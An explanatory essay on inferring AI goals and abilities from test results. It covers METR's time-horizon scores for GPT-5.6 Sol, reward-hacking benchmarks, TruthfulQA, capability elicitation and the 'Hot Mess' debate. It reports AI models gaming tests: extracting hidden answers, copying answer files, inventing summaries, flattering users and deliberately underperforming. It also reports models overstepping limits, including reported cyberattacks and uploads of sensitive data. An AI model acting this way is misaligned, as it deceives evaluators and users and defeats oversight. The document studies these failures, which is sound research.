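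The dispute over the woman who drinks tea on 88% of mornings is harder to classify. She may prefer tea, or she may prefer coffee and reliably choose what she likes less. If wanting something is a pattern in behaviour, as Dennett held, the second explanation is a clumsy way to say that she wants tea. But if her wants are states of her brain or feelings, the two explanations make different claims about her, and a friend who always buys her tea may be giving her the drink she likes less.

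## AI systems that succeed at something other than the intended task

A tester can score an AI model without deciding what the model's goal is. The tester sets a task, and usually a program checks the result and records a pass or a failure. But no program checks everything the tester had in mind, so a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. An observer would then judge that the model succeeded if they assumed its goal was to pass the check, but that it failed if they assumed its goal was to do the task.

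Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is scoring well on a task's measure in a way the designer did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early example from a boat-racing game. The program steering the boat never finished the race, but it was very good at collecting power-ups, which it did by speeding round in circles.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The non-profit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The curve has the form

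chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the human time, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. One of the measure's creators corrected that misreading in a METR (2026) note. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

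METR calls it cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. The model Sol sometimes revealed information about a task's hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

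| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If the goal is to complete the task within the rules, the estimate is 11.3 hours, which is the task length at which Sol succeeds half the time when it is free to try cheating. If the goal is to get a pass by any means, the estimate is more than 270 hours. The 71-hour estimate is also based on the first goal, but it excludes attempts in which METR detected cheating.

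How a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It passes three by cheating and, without cheating, solves four and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the 40% figure is below one half, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon by that count and within it by the other two.

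Anyone who leaves out the cheating attempts assumes that Sol would otherwise have succeeded in them about as often as in the rest. If Sol cheated mainly when it could find no honest solution, leaving those attempts out removes likely failures and overstates its ability. If it cheated because cheating was quicker, counting them as failures understates its ability.

METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". It regards any horizon above 16 hours measured with these tasks as unreliable. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond them, where its shape is mostly guesswork. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

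The choice of goal also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A horizon of more than 270 hours would put Sol far ahead of both, but a fair comparison would also have to count the other models' cheating as success.

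How METR counted cheating made much less difference to the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In November 2025 METR used another model to look for reward hacking in 385 runs. It flagged 27, and human reviewers judged 14 of those to be real. Counting the 14 as failures reduced the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The higher estimate is about 1.4 times the lower one, compared with at least 23 times for Sol.

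METR based its view of Sol's ability on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

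### How often models exploit a test

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings that allow this. In one, a customer service assistant can improve its ratings by offering the feedback link less often to angry customers. In another, an assistant must summarise several articles, but one is missing, and it can pass the check by inventing a summary of the missing one.

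Every leading model in the study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often. The study appeared in May 2026, but these models date from 2025.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason through problems. After this training, the models gamed the settings 32% to 170% more often, and the increase was much larger in coding tasks than in others. Greater ability may explain some of the increase, because before the training the models struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings and so could not exploit them.

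In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could do honestly but that also contained shortcuts. He scored separately whether each run's answer was correct and whether the model had used an exploit. He also made harder versions that required more honest work but left the same shortcuts open. These are his results for four of the models.

| Model | Correct | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on hard tasks |
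|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |

All 13 models used exploits at least as often on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, although the increases were too small to be statistically significant for models whose rates on the easy tasks were near zero. A model's record on easy tasks may therefore understate how often it would use exploits on hard ones.

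Some later tests found much higher rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Rogero describes an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. Another model classified 63% of Claude's successful runs as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

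OpenAI's own figure for Sol is far lower. According to Transformer, the company simulated coding tasks from its employees' work and found that in about 1 of every 400 tasks, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This category also differs from cheating on a test, since it includes uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

These rates don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. *BAITBENCH* measures how agents behave when someone has deliberately placed a shortcut in the task. Cursor's 63% is a share of successes, not of all attempts. OpenAI's simulation covers ordinary work, which may offer fewer shortcuts. So no single percentage describes how often 2026 models reward hack. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models do it more often.

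A tester has to decide what counts as cheating before measuring how common it is. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent. When judging whether a test is valid, it does not consider whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that a solution was unwelcome. Whether a model misreads the task or knowingly cheats, its score may not measure the intended skill. NIST treats the model's willingness to go against what users mean as a separate and important issue.

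NIST also points out that a loophole makes comparisons unfair because it penalises models that follow the instructions more closely. In one of its examples, the testing company Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

### Text predictors judged as sources of truth

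A model can also do badly on a test because it is good at what its developers trained it to do. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text, mostly from the internet. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 repeated the popular myth that it can help.

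The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models are usually better at predicting text, but here they were generally less truthful. They did better than smaller models on similar questions that weren't based on a misconception, so they had not become worse at answering questions in general. The scores were low partly because Lin, Hilton and Evans had tried many of their draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded most of the ones it answered correctly.

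A calculation shows how better prediction can mean less truth. Suppose that 70% of the web pages that answer a question repeat a myth and 30% give the right answer. An imitator gives the myth a probability of 70%, while a truth-teller gives the right answer a probability of 99%. The average number of bits needed to record which answer a page gives is

- for the imitator, 0.7 × log2(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log2(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88;
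- for the truth-teller, 0.7 × log2(1/0.01) + 0.3 × log2(1/0.99) ≈ 4.7.

Fewer bits mean better predictions, so the imitator is far better at predicting text. But if each program answers the question by sampling from its probabilities, the imitator is right 30% of the time and the truth-teller 99%. Someone who calls the imitator stupid for repeating the myth is judging it as a source of truth, but its training rewarded it for matching what people write.

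Later training brought the two goals closer together. Developers began asking people to rate or compare a model's answers, then used reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with this extra training, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. In 2023 it reported that, before this training, GPT-4 did only slightly better on the test than its predecessor, but that it did much better afterwards.

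It is therefore fairer to judge chatbots by whether their answers are true now than it was with GPT-3. But people can still rate a false answer highly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a well-documented form of specification gaming.

### What an exploit shows about ability

When a model passes a test by exploiting it, some observers think the result shows real problem-solving ability, because the model found a way to pass that the people who wrote the test had missed. Others think the result shows nothing about the skill the test was meant to measure.

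The case for real ability is strongest when the exploit is difficult. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Anyone who scored those runs only on the assigned problems would have missed the models' considerable ability to break into computer systems.

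Other exploits take very little skill. In one of Thaman's examples, o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them. This took two steps, while an honest solution would have taken about eight. It shows that o3 can find and recognise a useful file, but that is a much smaller achievement than solving the task.

A model's success on a medical imaging task can be weak evidence that it has learned the intended skill. Rogero describes a study by John Zech and colleagues of models that learned to identify pneumonia from chest scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the models used clues about where a scan came from. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Recognising a hospital from a scan is a real skill, but a doctor who relied on such a model in a new hospital could miss sick patients.

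Both conclusions can be right because they concern different goals. An exploit is evidence that a model can pass a test somehow, but it is evidence that the model can do the intended task only if the exploit needs the same skills. For example, a model that works out how a grading program operates must understand some code, so its success is weak evidence that it can write code and no evidence that it can translate a poem.

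Whether something is an exploit can depend on the tester's purpose. Many programmers look up how someone else fixed a bug, and a customer who wants working software may be happy for a model to do the same. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model can fix bugs that nobody has solved before learns very little from a retrieved answer. The 63% of successes in Cursor's audit could therefore be useful to a customer but invalid as measurements of that ability.

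A model that uses an exploit may still be able to do the task honestly. Thaman made exploits harder by checking each step and restricting access to files, among other changes. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but the share of correct answers barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the models had needed the exploits to get those answers right, the share of correct answers should have fallen by several points. Some of the exploits were probably unnecessary, and others may have produced wrong answers.

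A score based only on correct answers hides the use of exploits. On that measure, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost equal, at 87.9% and 88.5%, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 used none. The share of runs in which o3 was correct without an exploit is between 76.1%, if every exploit led to a correct answer, and 87.9%, if none did. The separate totals for correctness and exploits don't show where in that range it falls.

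### Reporting scores with their assumptions

Testers can avoid much of the confusion by publishing several scores and stating the goal behind each. METR did this for Sol, and Thaman did it by reporting correctness and exploits separately. Thaman's table would be more informative if it divided the runs into four groups: correct without an exploit, correct with one, wrong without one, and wrong with one. Readers could then calculate any total they needed.

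Which score matters depends on the decision. A company that plans to give a model access to its code needs to know how often the model finishes the job within the rules and how often it breaks them. Someone assessing whether a model could get round security restrictions should count exploits as successes, because that ability is the danger. A researcher who wants to know how well a model can program needs a test with as few loopholes as possible, because counting exploits as failures or leaving them out doesn't show what the model would have done without the loopholes.

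These scores all depend on testers detecting exploits. An exploit they miss counts as an honest success, even in a score that treats cheating as failure. The monitor METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had caught 95% of known cases in a trial on other models, but those may have been the easier ones to spot. METR's figure of 11.3 hours for Sol could be too high because of missed exploits, but it could also be too low because some of the cheating may have been unnecessary.

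METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to other choices in the analysis as models completed more of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is substantial but far smaller than the effect of deciding whether Sol's cheating counts as success.

Testers can also have people judge the results of a task. In November 2026 METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. A model can't pass a task like this by finding the hidden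 answers to an automatic check, but it might still learn to produce designs that impress the researchers without being useful.

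## What an AI system's failure shows about its ability

A model may pass a test through a loophole without having the ability the tester wanted to measure, or it may have that ability and still fail. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the subject but fails because of nerves. They argue that researchers often suspect a language model of passing without the ability, but rarely of failing despite having it.

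### Passes, failures and willingness

Duckworth and colleagues noted that people need both ability and motivation to do very well on a test, so a low score may mean that either is missing. Similarly, an AI system's pass is strong evidence of ability, but its failure is strong evidence of inability only if the system was trying.

Bayes' rule shows how much the tester's assumption about willingness matters. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do a task. A system that can do the task passes 95% of the time if it is willing and never if it is unwilling. A system that can't do the task passes 5% of the time by luck. If the tester is certain that the system is willing, the chance that it can do the task is 95% after a pass and 5% after a failure.

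Now suppose the system is as likely to be unwilling as willing. An able system then passes with a probability of 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475, and fails with a probability of 0.525. The chance that the system is able is

- 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05) ≈ 0.90 after a pass;
- 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.95) ≈ 0.36 after a failure.

Doubt about a system's willingness barely weakens the evidence from a pass, because unwilling systems don't pass. But it makes a failure much less informative. A failure was 19 times as likely from an unable system as from an able one when the system was certainly willing, but it is less than twice as likely when willingness is in doubt.

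Repeating the test may not help. The table shows how likely the system is to have the ability, given one failure and given ten in a row.

| What the tester believes about willingness | After one failure | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| The system is certainly willing | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| A coin toss decides it separately for each run | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| A coin toss decides it once for all runs | 0.36 | 0.46 |

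If willingness varies from run to run, an able system will almost certainly pass at least once in ten attempts. But if the system is unwilling throughout, it will fail every time, however able it is. In the last row, the probability that the system is able rises with repeated failures, because an unable system has a 40% chance of at least one lucky pass in ten attempts. That probability reaches 0.87 after 50 failures, for much the same reason that a score far below chance on a memory test suggests that the patient remembers the pictures. If an unable system could never pass by luck, the probability would stay at about one third however often the tester repeated the test.

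*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as beyond a model if the model's success rate is no higher than about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no successes in 128 attempts. This figure limits only how often the model succeeds under the test conditions. A model that was able to do the task but unwilling to do it in every attempt would also score 0 out of 128.

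A pass is weaker evidence of ability when a system without the ability could easily pass too. Suppose a loophole raised such a system's chance of passing from 5% to 40%. If a system were equally likely to be willing or unwilling, a pass would then leave only a 54% chance that it had the ability.

### Measuring the component skills first

One way to separate ability from willingness is to test a model's skills on their own, then see whether it uses them in a larger task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with toy blocks in a simulated world that the models read about and acted on through text. They use "goal-directedness" in a narrower sense than MacDermott and colleagues, to mean how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it is given. Their formula is

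goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but the measurements typically varied by about 10%. Averaging four of them halves the typical error, and the models' instructions stated that repeated measurements would help.

| Task | What the model has to do |
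|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Choose two equal towers and also build them, despite random errors and distractions |
| Combined | Choose and build two equal towers without knowing the heights in advance |

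Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately: estimating a block's height, thinking of possible arrangements, working out how tall the towers would be, picking the best arrangement, and building one on request. They then simulated how well each model would do on the larger tasks if it used these skills fully.

For example, two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.4. It has gained 1.4 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. A model that measures badly and could average only 16 centimetres would score 1 if it reached that average, although its towers would be shorter than the first model's.

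The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but still seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

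A model's goal-directedness also didn't always match its performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement on request but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues took as a sign that they were measuring a stable property.

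Encouragement made only a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at information gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what it could have achieved.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that made no effort on either would seem to lack the skills, and might get a high score for using the few it appeared to have. The method also assumes that a model knows how to combine its skills. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to do this, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

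A low score also doesn't show that a model had no goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. An observer who assumed that goal could find it sensible to measure each block once.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory distinguish unwillingness from inability, even if a stone replaced their cheese-seeking mouse. But a stone has no options, so the fraction is undefined and the stone's failure to reach the cheese can't be scored.

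Testers can also supply part of the answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, compares a model's success on a step when it gets no help, correct answers to the earlier steps, or wrong ones. If a model picks the right two blocks when the tester gives it their heights, it can evidently choose between blocks. The tester would still need a separate measuring test to find out whether the model couldn't measure the blocks or just didn't do so.

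### Consistent and scattered errors

Some models give the same wrong answer every time, while others give different answers on different runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to investigate whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They start from the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the target. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

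Suppose two models estimate the height of a block that is 8 centimetres tall. One always answers 9, while the other answers 7 half the time and 9 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 1. The first model's error is all bias because its answer never changes, while the second's is all variance because its average answer is correct.

These shares depend on the target the observer chooses. Suppose the block stands on a base 1 centimetre thick and the observer wants the total height, 9 centimetres. The model that always gives 9 now makes no error. The other model's answers are as scattered as before, with a variance of 1, but they now also have a squared bias of 1, so its error-incoherence falls from 100% to 50%.

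Hägele and colleagues note that bias exists only relative to a target, so they mostly used tasks with a clear right answer. These included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and coding problems scored by automatic checks. Their open-ended questions about safety had no target, so they measured only how much the answers varied.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and several sizes of Qwen3. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied more.

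The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as scattered, and the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance without affecting the bias.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected that bias, or consistent error, can come from a lack of ability as well as from a different goal. In one of the paper's experiments, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Their errors were fairly consistent because they couldn't follow the path, and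 nobody would say they were aiming somewhere else. RobertM also pointed out that a model that makes hardly any errors could still have very high error-incoherence. A reply from the paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and said that the study had measured only whether errors were consistent across samples.

Another LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that the link between long reasoning and varied answers may come from the questions. A short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer one could be built for almost any answer. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model was used. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that scattered errors may have at least three causes that need different remedies.

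A consistent wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacked ability or was pursuing another goal. The model could have learned something false, misread the question or been aiming for a different result. Mixed results can be more informative. If a model writes a working program in 10 of 30 attempts, it can evidently write one, and the other 20 show that it is unreliable.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes inability from unreliability with an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks four times each. If it solves six tasks every time and the rest never, four tasks seem to be beyond it. If it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, it can do almost all of them, but not reliably. Both patterns could produce 24 successes in 40 attempts, so an overall pass rate of 60% would not show the difference.

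### Drawing out a model's abilities

Researchers have found that some models deliberately underperform on certain tests. Misunderstandings and badly designed tests can also lower a score. Evaluators therefore try to get a model to show what it can do, which they call capability elicitation.

The simplest way to check whether a failure shows a lack of ability is to improve the instructions, give examples or provide tools. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

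Whether a model fails can also depend on the form its answer must take. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, and this often gave better results. A model can evidently track grammar better than it can answer questions about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model understands that people can hold false beliefs. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one.

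Better prompts and tools remove obstacles for a model that would do the task if it could, but they may do nothing for a model that understands the instructions and is unwilling to follow them. The evaluator also has to make sure that a prompt doesn't contain part of the answer and that a tool doesn't do the part of the task being tested.

Another method is to train the model further on the task, which changes the model instead of relying on its cooperation. Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this on models whose abilities researchers had deliberately hidden, so they knew what the training should recover. Training on good demonstrations was effective, and sometimes also recovered hidden abilities on other tasks. When researchers could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked. Training was less dependable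 without high-quality demonstrations, which may not exist if the model's hidden ability exceeds any person's.

This method assumes that training brings out an ability instead of teaching a new one. An evaluator can check this by giving the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If the first model needs only ten examples to succeed and the second needs more, the first probably already had most of the ability. The distinction matters less to someone who wants to know what a model could do after a user trains it further.

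Evaluators can also compare a model's results on similar problems in a formal test and in ordinary work, or under different consequences for a high score. A large difference suggests that the lower result understates the model's ability. This assumes that the problems are equally hard and that the model tries in at least one of the settings.

### Odd errors and strange intelligence

A system may be pursuing the goal an observer assumes and still make a mistake that almost no person would make. For example, a program that recognises images may label a picture correctly, then mislabel it after changes too small for people to see. Some critics have argued that such errors show that the program's apparent understanding is superficial. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared such programs to a Potemkin village, a fake settlement that looks convincing only from the right place.

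Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that a few odd errors don't show that a system lacks intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they tie general intelligence to achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. A system can be far better than people at achieving some of these goals and far worse at achieving others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a pattern of abilities like our own "familiar intelligence" and a very different pattern "strange intelligence".

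They compare a program's odd errors with optical illusions. People misjudge the lengths of lines in some drawings. A being immune to the illusion might find this ridiculous, but nobody takes it as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that image programs respond consistently to features of a picture that people can't see. A program that mislabels an altered picture may therefore be using real information in an unfamiliar way.

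Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence is a single quantity like height. If it were, failing at something any child can do would put a system below a child, and the argument would fail. They apply the same reasoning to successes. A high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system has the other abilities that people with high scores usually have.

They claim only that odd errors don't disprove high intelligence "on their own". An error is still evidence about the system's ability at the task where it happened, and many errors across many kinds of task would count against general intelligence by their own definition. A highly intelligent system can also be unsafe to use. A self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement is dangerous at that junction, however impressive its other abilities are.

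### Testing the claim that a system was not trying

Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain failures by uneven ability, while other defenders of a system may say that it wasn't trying. This second defence could excuse any failure. For example, a failed exam would not refute someone who claimed that a stone is a brilliant mathematician with no interest in proofs.

Under Bayes' rule, an excuse for failure, such as unwillingness, can weaken the evidence against an ability, but it doesn't usually provide evidence for one. If a tester starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system has an ability, and a 50% chance that it is willing to use it, one failure lowers the chance of ability to about 1 in 1,800. If the system were certain to be willing, the same failure would lower it to about 1 in 19,000. The excuse makes a large difference, but the ability remains very unlikely without other evidence for it.

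An explanation that excuses a failure can be tested if it predicts something besides that failure. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of the mirror test, in which researchers mark an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal might recognise itself but not care about the mark. A researcher could check this by putting a similar mark where the animal can see it without a mirror. If the animal ignores that mark too, its failure in the mirror test is little evidence about self-recognition. If it removes the visible mark at once, indifference is a poor explanation for the failure.

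Millière and Rathkopf also propose that an obstacle legitimately excuses a failure only if it makes performance worse and is separate from the ability being judged. They discuss a dispute about puzzles in which models complete patterns of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If so, models with such a tool should do much better. Critics could still argue that keeping track of positions is part of solving the puzzle, so the two sides also need to agree on what the ability includes.

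Anyone who excuses a model's failure as a lack of motivation should say beforehand which changes would make the model try, just as Yudkowsky required people to say beforehand what a supposed preference predicts. If the model fails because it doesn't want a high score, its results should change when the consequences of scoring well change, even if the questions stay equally hard, but if it lacks the ability, its results should depend mainly on how hard the questions are.

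Evidence from inside a system can also help. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned a form of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the networks developed a general method for finding the answers while memorised answers were still interfering with their results. Their test scores improved later, as the memorised answers faded. The evidence that these networks had more ability than they showed therefore included a mechanism that researchers could identify, as well as the later improvement.

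Failed attempts at elicitation should also count against the excuse that a system was able to pass but had other goals, and they count for more if the method has a good record of revealing known hidden abilities in other models. Suppose that after further training an able system passes 90% of the time, whatever its earlier goals, while an unable one still passes 5% of the time. If a system had a 0.36 chance of being able after failing once before training, a second failure after training lowers that chance to 0.06. But if training gets able systems to pass only 30% of the time, as might happen on a task that nobody can demonstrate well, the second failure lowers the chance only to 0.29.
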